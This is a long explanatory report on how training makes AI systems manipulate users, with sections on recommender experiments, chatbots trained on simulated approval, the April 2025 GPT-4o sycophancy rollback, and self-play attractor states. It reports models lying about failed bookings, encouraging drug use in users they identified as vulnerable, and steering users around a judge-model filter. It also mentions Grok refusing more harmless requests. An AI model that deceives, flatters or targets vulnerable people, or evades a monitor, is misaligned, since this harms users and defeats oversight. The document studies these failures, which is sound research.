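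Initial reward can still lead a system to change people as a side effect, though it looks safest because the system gains nothing by changing judgments that don't affect its reward. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition will push him into poetry, where he comes to hate being a poet, and will then keep him there because his earlier self wanted it.

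ParetoUD, one of the paper's own proposals, avoids harming any version of the person, but the versions often disagree so much that doing nothing is the only option that meets this standard, as may happen in Bob's case. The paper assumes throughout that designers know how people's judgments change. Carroll and colleagues argue that this strengthens their conclusion, because choosing between objectives remains difficult even with perfect information.

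### Recommenders that changed simulated readers

Researchers have mostly used simulated people to test whether models learn such conversions through training. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated users whose tastes drift toward whatever seems convenient given the content they have been seeing. In two regions of the space of possible tastes, users choose less randomly, so a recommender can get more engagement by moving them there. The simulated news site created the same incentive, because an audience with fewer or stronger interests was easier to predict.

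Carroll and colleagues trained one recommender myopically and another to maximize engagement over a long horizon. The long-horizon recommender pulled users strongly away from their original tastes and into one narrow range of tastes. The myopic one did this much less. The researchers then retrained both with a penalty for changing users. In effect, the penalized reward is the sum of three objectives in the table: real-time reward, initial reward and natural shifts reward. To estimate how tastes would have changed naturally, the researchers simulated users who received random recommendations.

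The table gives the total value of the items that users chose, as judged by three sets of tastes.

| Recommender | Tastes at the time | Initial tastes | Natural tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender got 31% more engagement than the myopic one, but judged by their original preferences, users would have found its choices worthless. With the penalty, the sum of the three scores rose from 6.33 to 16.05, as expected, since the recommender was trained on that sum. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but it was 30%, enough to matter to a company that earns money from engagement. The penalized recommender ended up with less engagement than the plain myopic one.

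A real company also can't observe its users' tastes directly, so Carroll and colleagues trained a second model to infer tastes from records of what users saw and chose, and used it in place of the users. The penalty still worked when the recommender trained against this model. The penalized recommender's true sum was 15.52, compared with 3.36 for the unpenalized version. The model ranked the recommenders correctly, but it estimated the sum for the worst one, the unpenalized version, at 7.17, more than twice the true figure.

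Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) studied political news recommendation in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*. By their definition, a recommender exploits "user tampering" if, in some situation, it recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend if recommendations had no effect on users' later preferences. This follows the same logic as the gripper experiment, with users' tastes in place of the gripper.

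Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender makes 30 recommendations to a user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on any other. Whenever a left-wing user sees a right-wing article, their chance of clicking on left-wing articles rises, up to a maximum of 75%. The reverse holds for right-wing users, and nothing polarizes centrists. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on research suggesting that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarization.

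The recommender used ordinary Q-learning, which is guaranteed to approach the best policy in a problem this simple. With left-wing users, it learned to spend roughly the first quarter of the session finding out what the user liked, the second quarter showing mainly right-wing articles, and the rest showing left-wing ones. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and it showed centrists what they liked. Centrists serve as a control because they were the only users the recommender could not polarize.

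A rough calculation shows how recommending right-wing articles first can increase total clicks from the strong left user. Thirty left-wing articles would get 12 clicks at the original 40% chance of a click. If eight right-wing articles were enough to raise that chance to 75%, they would get 0.8 clicks and the remaining 22 recommendations, all left-wing, would get 16.5, for a total of 17.3.

Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a simple policy that recommends at random for the first ten articles and then sticks with the source that has done best. It did about as well as the learned policy. This worries them because training kept producing the manipulative policy when a less manipulative one was nearly as good. But about a third of the random recommendations come from the opposing side, so the simple policy accidentally polarizes users too. The comparison doesn't show how well a recommender could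 do without polarizing anyone.

Both simulations show that ordinary training can find and use a way to change people when one exists, but they don't measure how easily real people change. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting in which reinforcement learning would act on the incentive, and Kasirzadeh and Evans describe their simulation as highly abstracted.

### Training a chatbot on simulated approval

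Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, gave the first detailed demonstration of a related problem in language models. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, in four kinds of conversation:

- In therapy-talk, users describe a harmful habit that they want to continue.
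- In booking-assistance, users ask for a ticket or reservation, but the booking tool always fails, and users can't see that it has.
- In action-advice, users wonder whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, for the first time.
- In political-questions, users ask about a political topic in a way that suggests their own view.

Another language model played the user and rated each answer from 1 to 10 as that user would. After each round of conversations, Williams and colleagues treated the top sixteenth as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. They then trained the model with KTO, which makes answers like the thumbs-up ones more likely and answers like the thumbs-down ones less likely, and collected new conversations with the updated model. The conversations lasted only one or two exchanges.

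Before this training, the model's behavior was almost entirely acceptable, except for some of its advice on what to do. Within a few rounds, it began to encourage drug use and theft, claim that failed bookings had succeeded, leave out the dangers of things users were considering, and agree with extreme political views. Gemma 2, a different family of models, changed in similar ways at all three sizes tested.

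In those runs every simulated user rewarded bad answers. For therapy-talk, Williams and colleagues then made most users reward good advice and only a minority reward encouragement of their harmful habits. The model could see a short profile of each user, and the profiles of the minority described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when this minority was 2% of users, the model learned to encourage their habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

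Such a small share can be enough if the model can distinguish vulnerable users from everyone else. Suppose a harmful answer gains 3 rating points with a vulnerable user and loses 3 with anyone else, and 2% of users are vulnerable. If the model can't distinguish them, giving everyone harmful answers lowers the average rating by 0.98 × 3 − 0.02 × 3, or 2.88 points. If it can, giving harmful answers only to vulnerable users raises the average by 0.02 × 3, or 0.06 points. This gain shrinks if fewer users are vulnerable, but it never becomes negative, because no one else gets the harmful answers.

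The model learned to target vulnerable users even faster when their profiles didn't mention gullibility. In these follow-up experiments, half the users were vulnerable, and the only visible difference was that they liked red and the others liked blue. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" had made the model more careful. When the users' opening messages were drawn from identical starting points, the model could identify vulnerable users only from how they responded. In that setup, it acted harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with others.

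### Safety data and a judge model

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent this by mixing standard safety examples into each round of training. Even when these made up as much as 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behavior in therapy-talk. They improved the model's scores on public tests of toxicity and sycophancy (the tendency to flatter or agree with users), but those tests had barely detected the effects of the harmful training. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the tests showed no difference from the original model. A test that doesn't include the cue for vulnerability doesn't trigger the behavior the model learned.

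They also had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked in every setting. In therapy-talk and political-questions, the filter caught most of the harmful conversations, yet the model still became harmful by learning from the borderline ones that remained. If mildly indulgent answers consistently earn higher ratings than firm ones, training can make a model more indulgent than any example it was trained on.

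In booking-assistance, the filter stopped the model from learning to lie about bookings. The model instead learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. GPT-4o-mini often let these conversations through, even though the researchers had told it that users couldn't see the failed bookings and that hiding an error was deceptive.

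This is the clearest case of steering in the experiments. The model couldn't make a booking, and users disliked hearing so. It learned to lead them to stop wanting one, which gave them less reason to be dissatisfied. Lying had been another way to get a good rating, and once the filter blocked it, training favored steering more.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A well-known case involved real user feedback. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

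OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that user feedback sometimes favors agreeable answers, which probably amplified the shift. Memory made the effect worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

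The warning signs before release were weak. OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and gave more weight to the positive results. The release began on Thursday, April 24, and was complete the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had decided something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

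This account supports part of Williams and colleagues' explanation. Ratings from real users can favor agreeable answers, and a trial that measures approval may not detect the problem because agreeable answers raise approval. The account is weaker evidence about the cause, because OpenAI changed several things at once, called its explanation an early assessment, and did not report on a version of the update without the new signal. OpenAI described a change in the model and did not report that ChatGPT's users had become easier to please.

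In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. The analysis of horizons suggests that this could help or hurt. If people tire of flattery, training with a longer horizon will take that into account, as it does with clickbait. But a longer horizon also increases the incentive to make users easier to satisfy.

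### Are real users as easy to change?

The obvious objection to the experiments is that simulated users behave as their designers specify. In the recommender experiments, a formula determined how users' tastes changed. In therapy-talk, the designers generated the vulnerable users' profiles by prompting for people the chatbot could easily convince. Real people may notice manipulation, resent it or leave.

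Williams and colleagues concede that parts of their setup are unrealistic, including the tool that always fails and the harmful actions that reliably lead to happier users. They say they wanted to show that such behavior can emerge, not to estimate how often it does. Their results require only that a small minority of real users reward harmful answers, and they give reasons to expect such a minority. Some people like having their views confirmed, some rate an answer before its harm becomes apparent, and some can't see what a chatbot did on their behalf.

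A forum post about the work, *On targeted manipulation and deception when optimizing LLMs*, adds that the number of vulnerable users probably matters more than their share. A model can talk about Paris even if less than 5% of its training data is about Paris. OpenAI reported 500 million weekly users at the time of the GPT-4o episode, and 2% of that would be 10 million people. But a large number is not enough, because vulnerable users also have to give feedback and the model has to be able to recognize them.

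Williams and colleagues did not test on real users, because repeatedly deploying such models would have been expensive and possibly unethical. They point to a 2024 study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, in which models trained on human feedback learned to convince human evaluators that wrong answers were right. They regard this as a conservative comparison, since a model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will rate it and can't adapt to that person's weaknesses.

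There is also some evidence from a commercial product. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training a chatbot partly on a prediction of whether users would respond with a "love" reaction. The researchers randomly assigned real users to models trained with no weight, a moderate weight, or a heavy weight on this signal, and each model answered at least a million prompts. Models with more weight on the signal received more love reactions, but the one with the heaviest weight also began ending conversations unnecessarily. This may be because warm goodbyes attract love reactions, although the experiment didn't establish that. Training on user feedback therefore changed the course of conversations, but there is no sign that it changed what users liked.

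Researchers can also measure how people respond instead of assuming it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments that measured changes in the beliefs and behavior of people in the United States, Britain and India.

### Exploiting users or making them easier to serve

Even if the simulated users were perfectly realistic, most of what Williams and colleagues found would not amount to changing users. The therapy-talk model's users already rewarded encouragement, and the model learned to encourage them. It did not choose its users, and a single exchange was too short to change their tastes. Williams and colleagues call this behavior "feedback gaming" and reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes, such as to a person's values.

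Action-advice comes closer to teaching a model to change users. The model's first answer affects whether the simulated user tries the harmful activity, and if the user does, the good experience that follows can raise later ratings. The model therefore earns reward by changing what happens to the user, but only because the designers made harmful choices turn out well. Williams and colleagues also tried conversations of up to ten steps, which would give a model more time to influence people. Training became unstable, and the longer conversations did not produce significantly more harm than one or two exchanges. The researchers attribute this to their weak training method and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective.

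One could apply Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition directly by training two copies of a model on long conversations with simulated users. The first copy's users can change how they rate later answers because of what the model says, while the second copy's users keep fixed standards. Both copies can learn to flatter people who already like flattery, but only the first can get higher ratings by teaching people to like it. If the first copy flatters new users more than the second does, even when those users dislike flattery at first, training has taught it to change users.

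With real people, a company could instead compare users by randomly giving half of them an old assistant and half a new one trained on feedback. Suppose that after a year the new assistant's average rating is 8 and the old one's is 7, and the company then gives everyone the old assistant. If the new assistant had only learned whom to flatter, its former users should now rate the old one at about 7, like everyone else. If it had made them easier to please, they should rate the old one above 7. They might also rate it below 7 because they had come to expect flattery, in which case the new assistant would have made them harder for any other assistant to satisfy.

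## Where do language models take a conversation that nobody directs?

When a conversation has no user and no task, each reply depends only on the instructions and replies before it. Researchers create this situation by having two instances of the same model talk to each other, which is called a self-play conversation. Many models then settle into an attractor state, a pattern of content or style that conversations reach from many starting points and then keep to. The pattern varies by model and changes with training. Researchers have much less evidence on whether a model performs better in its attractor state.

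### The "spiritual bliss" pattern

The best-known attractor state comes from tests by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Anthropic described the tests in May 2025 in the system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the new model's abilities and risks. It connected two instances of Opus 4 and gave them a minimal prompt, such as one saying that they had complete freedom.

In 90–100% of these conversations, the two instances quickly turned to consciousness and the nature of their own existence. Their tone was warm and enthusiastic throughout. They then moved from philosophy to thanking each other profusely and using spiritual or poetic language. By turn 30, most conversations had turned to cosmic unity or collective consciousness, often with Sanskrit words, strings of emoji, or messages containing little but a stage direction for silence. Across 200 conversations of 30 turns, the word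 "consciousness" appeared an average of 96 times per conversation, and one conversation contained 2,725 spiral emoji.

Anthropic had not intentionally trained Opus 4 to do this. Even when another model gave Opus 4 a specific task or role in automated safety tests, about 13% of interactions entered the same pattern within 50 turns. In one of them, Opus 4 started by planning a covert network with cryptocurrency mixing and dead drops, and ended by writing verse in the style of Zen Buddhism.

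When Anthropic let the instances end the conversation at any time, the instances stopped after about seven turns. By then they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other but had not reached the spiritual phase.

### Different models end in different places

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) repeated the experiment with 200 conversations for each of several Claude models. Opus 4.1 ended in spiritual bliss in 32% of its conversations, and no model from the 4.5 generation onward did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by exchanging single emoji in 66% and 57% of their conversations. Mythos Preview talked mostly about its uncertainty over its own experiences, and 55% of its conversations ended in coherent but circular discussion of why the conversation would not end. The average number of emoji per conversation fell from 1,306 for Opus 4.1 to 0.2 for Opus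 4.5, then rose to 37 for Mythos Preview.

Models from other companies end these conversations differently. In early 2026, researchers had several models each talk to a copy of itself for 30 turns, using five open-ended prompts. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 tended to design systems and procedures, which it then revised repeatedly. xAI's Grok drifted into excited nonsense. Claude Opus 4.5 got stuck less than the others, though its two instances spent many turns saying goodbye.

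GPT-5.2 drifted toward its usual ending even when the researchers chose the topic in advance. Asked to talk about climbing, the two instances began by offering each other training plans and ended up repeating a slogan about how climbing grades vary from gym to gym. The researchers then tried a system prompt (standing instructions for the whole conversation) that forbade frameworks, numbered versions, code, decision trees and other features of the usual ending. That conversation began as a reflection on why busy days can feel empty, but by turn 22 the instances had produced a branching procedure for choosing a ten-minute task. Only combining the ban with the climbing topic kept the conversation on its subject in three runs, and even then the instances analyzed falls as chains of cause and effect.

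The same researchers looked for the origin of these patterns in OLMo, an open model whose developers publish copies saved at different points in training. OLMo's conversations became repetitive during supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Late in that stage, the two instances repeated the same offers of help in exact loops in all five conversations. After the next stage, which trains on comparisons between better and worse answers, the conversations became varied again and included programming tutorials and fantasy stories. Early in reinforcement learning they covered physics and gene editing, but after 2,300 steps four of the five had become calm exchanges about listening and waiting. The finished OLMo models' conversations had no single typical ending, though many ended in long goodbyes.

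These differences are rough because there are only five conversations per copy. They still suggest that further training, after a model first learns to predict text, can change how its conversations end, and that it can remove a loop as well as create one.

### Measuring the pull between two models

In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) measured such endings and tested what happens when two different models talk. They used 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics, in which one participant supported a proposal and the other opposed it. Their main comparison covered seven models. They also ran Claude Opus 4.5 against itself in shorter debates.

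They converted each reply into a list of 384 numbers, so that replies with similar content and style lie close together. They then subtracted the average for the topic, so that the result reflected how a model debated more than the topic itself. A model's endpoint on a topic is its final reply when it debates itself.

The basin separation score compares the distance between models with the spread within one. For model A, it is

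S = (average squared distance between A's endpoints and those of the nearest other model) / (average squared distance between A's endpoints and their own center)

The scores ranged from 1.50 for Nvidia's Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash. Ko and Geiping treat any score above one as a sign that a model's endpoints are separate from its nearest neighbor's. However, the formula can't produce a score below one. If W is the spread of a model's endpoints around their center, and D is the distance between the centers of A and its neighbor B, the score works out as

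S = 1 + W(B)/W(A) + D²/W(A)

Two models with the same center and spread would score 2, even though their endpoints overlap completely. Four of the eight models scored below 2, so the score doesn't show that the endpoints are separate.

Other results from the same experiments are more persuasive. The models' replies began in a shared region and moved apart as the debates continued. When Ko and Geiping repeated some debates with different random seeds, each model's replies returned to a similar region. The replies also moved apart when both participants were neutral discussants, so the assigned roles did not cause the separation.

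When two different models debated each other, they usually ended up closer together than when each debated itself. Pair contraction, the percentage by which the distance between their endpoints shrank, averaged 23.6% over 17 pairs. It was 68% for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano, and −1.3% for Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash, which ended up slightly further apart.

Ko and Geiping used a measure called partnerward pull to find which model moved, since contraction doesn't show this. They drew a line from where a model ends when it debates itself to where its partner ends when it debates itself. Partnerward pull is how far along this line the model ends when the two debate each other. It is 0 if the model stays level with its own usual endpoint and 1 if it gets as far as its partner's. Claude Haiku had the lowest average pull, 0.266, and GPT-4.1 nano the highest, 0.665. But GPT-4.1 nano appears in only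 one of the 17 pairs, with GPT-4o mini, so its figure may not hold for other partners. Haiku's figure is more reliable because it debated five models, and each of them moved further toward Haiku than Haiku moved toward it.

Chance can also produce some pull toward the partner. If a model debating itself happens to end unusually far from its partner's region, its next debate will probably end nearer, whichever model it debates, and this counts as pull. This effect alone could produce a pull of nearly 0.5 if the two models' usual endpoints differ little compared with the random variation between runs. Contraction doesn't have this bias, so it is better evidence that the models influence each other.

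The models also moved sideways off the line between them, by an average of 0.73 to 0.89 of its length, depending on the model. A conversation between two models is therefore not just a compromise between their separate habits.

To interpret these movements, Ko and Geiping had another model rate the replies for traits such as agreement and flattery. Claude Haiku commented on the conversation itself the most, with an average score of 0.33, compared with 0.12 for the next model, Qwen 3.5. Claude Haiku's partners also made more such comments than they did when debating themselves. Similarly, models flattered more when their partner was Gemini Flash Lite, GPT-4o mini or Qwen 3.5. A model can therefore shift a conversation toward its own habits by changing how its partner replies, although nothing in these debates rewarded it for doing so.

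### Bliss and safety scores

Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, found spiritual bliss in models from four companies, including one of the newer Anthropic models from which Anthropic had reported it was gone. They had each of seven models talk to itself in five conversations of 60 messages. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the seven, then assigned each stretch of conversation to one of six phases, the last two being spiritual or meditative language and compression into symbols. Qwen3 235B, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash reached those two phases within the first half of the conversation and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not.

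The disagreement over Sonnet 4.5 probably comes from what each team counted. Anthropic's category covered only long runs of capitalized affirmations, infinity symbols and celebratory emoji. Anthropic counted plain exchanges of emoji separately, while Lopez-Sola and colleagues may have included some of them in their last phase. Lopez-Sola and colleagues also used longer conversations than Anthropic did. Models trained after May 2025 may have seen descriptions of the original finding in their training data, so finding the pattern in models from several companies doesn't prove that it arose independently at each company.

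Lopez-Sola and colleagues then tested whether the conversations affected safety. They placed a finished conversation before each of 300 harmful requests about subjects such as chemistry and biology, and compared the model's answers with and without it. The conversations raised the share of safe answers sharply for Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek, modestly for Grok and barely at all for GPT-4.1 nano. The Claude models had almost no room to improve because nearly all their answers were already safe.

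Conversations that ended in bliss were followed by larger gains than the others. But the bliss conversations came mainly from Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek, and the others from Grok and GPT-4.1 nano, so the difference may come from the models rather than the bliss. For DeepSeek, a conversation about arithmetic also made harmful requests less likely to succeed, which suggests that any long, calm conversation may be enough.

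A model can also become safer by refusing everything. To check for this, the researchers used harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill (stop) a Python process. Gemini and DeepSeek refused no more of these after the conversations than before, but Grok refused about six times as many.

### Agents with no task

The models in these experiments could only talk. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, by contrast, Szeider (2025) gave single agents a writable memory and a way to message a human operator. Szeider told each agent that it had no external task and could do what it wanted. The agent worked in ten cycles, and its last message in each cycle became a note to itself for the next.

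Szeider ran six models three times each and sorted the 18 runs into three patterns of activity.

| Model | Built projects | Ran experiments on itself | Developed theories about its own nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In one run, o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, started with how ants find food. It designed a search algorithm in which simulated ants leave warnings as well as trails, then wrote a program to test it. It could not run the program, but found four bugs by tracing through the code. A Gemini agent predicted that its first action in the next cycle would be to message the operator. It checked its memory instead, and spent the last cycle revising the experiment. An Opus agent moved from the Ship of Theseus, a puzzle about whether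 an object stays the same when all its parts are replaced, to theories of consciousness.

Three of the six models chose the same pattern in every run. If each run had drawn its pattern at random, with each pattern as likely as it was overall, at least three models would have been this consistent only about 3% of the time. Szeider set most models to vary their wording very little, which makes repeated runs more alike than they would be in normal use. This setting can't fully explain their consistency, because Grok ran with no deliberate randomness and still produced all three patterns.

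The instructions may have encouraged introspection, since they described the agent as existing in cycles and designed for "continuous exploration". But all the agents received the same instructions, so the instructions can't explain why GPT-5 built projects and Opus 4.1 philosophized. The operator's answers also mattered. When the Opus agent asked how to win the game it was playing with the operator, the operator replied that the game was finite because people are mortal, and the agent built its conclusion around this.

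These results also show that models without a task don't always repeat themselves. A model that saves a note about unfinished work has something to do in the next cycle, whereas two models exchanging compliments have no such record to return to.

### Which tasks do models choose?

Developers can also offer a model explicit choices between tasks. If agents generally moved toward situations they handle well, one might expect them to choose easy tasks. In Anthropic's 2025 tests, Claude Opus 4 weakly preferred them. It also strongly avoided harmful tasks and favored ones that left it free to choose what to do, but it had no consistent preference for any topic.

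Mythos Preview chose differently when Anthropic gave it pairs of tasks and had it complete whichever it preferred. Anthropic had generated 3,600 tasks, most of them based on real use of Claude. Each task received an Elo rating, the kind used for chess players, which rose whenever the model chose that task and rose more when the other task was highly rated. A separate model scored the tasks on qualities such as difficulty, which ranged from 0 for looking up a one-word answer to 10 for research.

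Harder tasks tended to get higher ratings, and this correlation was stronger for Mythos Preview than for any other Claude model tested. Across models, it appeared to increase with ability. Difficult tasks also tended to be novel (a correlation of 0.76) and complex (0.83), so the model may not be attracted to difficulty itself. Anthropic interprets the result as a preference for substantial tasks over trivial ones, and a follow-up test supports this. Mythos Preview liked inventing languages, but it liked the task much less when Anthropic reduced it to making a simple vocabulary list.

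This is evidence against a simple preference for easy tasks. It is weaker evidence against a preference for favorable ones, because a task can be hard in general and still suit a particular model, and Anthropic did not compare the model's choices with its success rate on each task. Mythos Preview also tended to prefer open-ended problems to well-defined ones. Inventing a language is difficult, but no test can show that the result is wrong, whereas a program can visibly fail to run. The model could therefore prefer difficult work and still tend to avoid work where failure is obvious.

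The model's choices depended somewhat on the question. Ratings stayed similar when Anthropic rephrased the request or asked which task would be more enjoyable or engaging, with correlations between 0.73 and 0.89. The correlation fell to 0.48 when it asked which task was most helpful, so the model's usual choices don't simply reflect its judgment of what would help people most.

Anthropic has released several newer models since April, so these results may not describe current versions of Claude. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the welfare assessment of the Mythos model released in November contained few surprises, but this is a general comment, not a measurement of how the model chooses tasks.

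### Drifting away from the assistant

Post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into a chatbot, teaches a model to write as a character, the helpful assistant. Over a long conversation, the model can drift away from that character. Ko and Geiping cite an experiment in which a version of Llama 2 talking to itself drifted significantly within eight rounds.

They also describe a 2026 study by Lu and colleagues that looks for this drift inside the model. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Lu and colleagues identified a direction in the space of these numbers, the Assistant Axis, along which a model moves when it departs from its usual persona. Researchers can therefore track the position of a model's replies on this axis from turn to turn. The models drifted most in conversations where they reflected on themselves or where the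 user was emotionally vulnerable.

Claude Opus 4 turned to self-reflection when nobody gave it a subject. This suggests a possible loop, in which the model raises the topic of its own consciousness, the topic weakens its usual persona, and the weakened persona makes a return to ordinary topics less likely. The spiritual phase may be a late stage of this drift. Researchers could test this by measuring the model's position on the axis at each turn of a self-play conversation, and by checking whether the spiritual phase still develops when they hold that position steady.

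### How a small bias can accumulate

One explanation for attractor states is that each reply slightly exaggerates the one before it. If a model tends to answer warmth with a little more warmth, two copies of it will grow warmer with each exchange. Ko and Geiping attribute this explanation of spiritual bliss to the writer Scott Alexander.

A simple calculation shows how this might work. Let w be the warmth of a message on some scale. Suppose each reply keeps 95% of the previous message's warmth and adds 0.1 of its own, so that

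next w = 0.95 × w + 0.1

Warmth stops changing at 2, because 0.95 × 2 + 0.1 = 2. A conversation that starts at 0 reaches 0.6 after seven replies and 1.6 after thirty, while one that starts at 4 falls to 2.4 after thirty. Conversations approach 2 from either side, so it is an attractor. If a user kept returning to business, so that each reply kept only half the previous warmth, warmth would settle at 0.2. Each reply adds the same bias of 0.1 in both cases, and that bias would be easy to miss when testing one reply at a time.

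This fits the gradual phases of the Opus 4 conversations and explains why those that ended after seven turns never became spiritual. It also fits a change in later models. Anthropic found that Opus 4 and 4.1 expressed increasing distress over several turns when simulated users criticized them, and sometimes mirrored a user's distress. Later models generally did neither, and their conversations in Anthropic's tests also stopped ending in bliss. The two changes may have a common cause, though much else changed between those models.

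A conversation can escalate even when the partner adds nothing new. When a user sent Mythos Preview only the word "hi" repeatedly, it was confused for about seven turns. It then began a story or a series of fun facts and escalated it over 50 to 100 turns, before its replies shrank to single emoji. Since the user's messages never changed, the escalation must have come from the model building on its own earlier replies. At times the model also tried to change its situation by getting the user to write something else, but at other times it invited another "hi".

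In Ko and Geiping's debates between neutral discussants, each model's opinion settled at a characteristic level instead of becoming more and more extreme. This is compatible with the calculation, in which warmth also settles, but it contradicts any account in which self-play pushes every tendency as far as it will go.

### Preference or collapse?

The small bias probably comes from training. Anthropic used a method that estimates which training examples contributed most to an output, and applied it to Mythos Preview's expressions of uncertainty about its experiences. The method often retrieved examples written to shape Claude's character, including some about uncertainty over consciousness. Uncertainty is also the most common topic of the model's self-play conversations. Differences in training also seem to explain why GPT-5 turns to projects and Opus 4.1 to philosophy. In experiments by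 Wang and colleagues, most free-writing essays were contemplative, even though there was no conversation partner to amplify a bias.

Models may reach these final states without preferring them. When Anthropic explained the experiment to Opus 4 and showed it the transcripts, the model described the conversations as positive and thought they should continue. But when instances of Opus 4 could leave, they left well before the spiritual phase. Mythos Preview's long discussions of how to end the conversation also look more like failed attempts to stop than like a state it sought. A preference for the opening topic, followed by accumulation, would explain these observations better than a preference for where the conversation ends.

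A third explanation is that models collapse because the situation is unfamiliar. Post-training mostly prepares a model to answer people who want something. In self-play, both participants offer help and neither has a request. With little relevant training, the model may fall back on whatever text is easiest to continue. OLMo's exact loops and GPT-5.2's repeated slogan fit this account well. Ko and Geiping also cite research in which models that repeatedly paraphrased a text ended up alternating between two versions, because text that has already appeared becomes more likely to appear again.

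If this is right, the conversation has drifted away from what was familiar in the model's training and settled into repetition. The repetition is familiar in a narrower sense, because each message resembles earlier ones in the same conversation. SMiRL rewards an agent for exactly this kind of familiarity. A language model can fall into repetition without that reward, because predicting text already favors repeating what came before.

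Collapse is a weaker explanation for the conversations that stayed coherent. Szeider's agents, given no task, pursued projects for ten cycles, and Mythos Preview wrote well-formed sentences about its inability to stop. OLMo's repeated messages were the polite offers of an assistant, so post-training partly produced the behavior it fell back on. Lopez-Sola and colleagues saw models refuse harmful requests more reliably after self-play, whereas one would expect refusals to weaken if self-play generally undid a model's training.

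The explanations may all be partly true, each for a different phase. Training may determine the opening topic, the accumulation of small biases may push the conversation to an extreme, and collapse may produce the strings of emoji at the end. Replacing a single message in the middle of a conversation could distinguish them. If small biases accumulate, a brief, dry reply at turn 15 should delay the spiritual phase by roughly the number of turns it took to build up the warmth that the reply removed. If the model prefers the spiritual phase, it should lead the conversation back there faster than it got there the first time. If collapse is the cause, a dry reply should make little difference unless it gives the model a task. Even a dull task should prevent the repetition for as long as the work lasts.

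### An attractor is not evidence of competence

None of this shows that a model performs better in its attractor state. In the calculation above, warmth settles at 2 because of how each reply depends on the last, and the formula does not include the model's abilities.

Self-play usually has no task on which success could be measured. The safety scores are the closest thing to a measure of success, but the researchers added the harmful requests after the conversation ended, and nothing in the conversation rewarded the model for preparing to refuse them. The improvement in the scores may be a side effect of the calm tone.

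Researchers could measure performance directly by inserting the same mathematics problems at turns 5, 15 and 30 of many self-play conversations, and after equally long conversations on other subjects. If Opus 4 solved the most problems in the spiritual phase, that phase would at least be favorable for mathematics. To test whether this helps explain why conversations go there, researchers would have to change where the model does well, as in the experiment with the robot's gripper. They could train one copy to solve problems only in plain, businesslike conversations and another only in poetic ones, with equal amounts of plain and poetic text in each copy's training, and then let each copy talk to itself. If both copies still ended in verse, success at mathematics would not be the reason.

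## Do deployed assistants steer their users, and do users follow?

A person using an assistant usually has a task to return to, unlike two copies of a model talking to each other, and can ignore a suggestion, change the subject or close the window. But assistants end many of their answers with a question or an offer, and people often take it up. Several studies measure how these follow-ups change what people say next, but there is almost no evidence on whether they lead people toward questions the assistant answers well.

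Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to dispute a tax bill, and the answer ends with an offer to draft a letter to the tax office. The offer may help the user, who needs a letter, and it may help the company by making the conversation longer. It moves the user toward something the model does well only if the model writes good letters but often gets tax law wrong. A longer conversation would be favorable to the model only if its training had rewarded length, and outside researchers seldom know how a company weights its training rewards.

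### Three hundred people's ChatGPT histories

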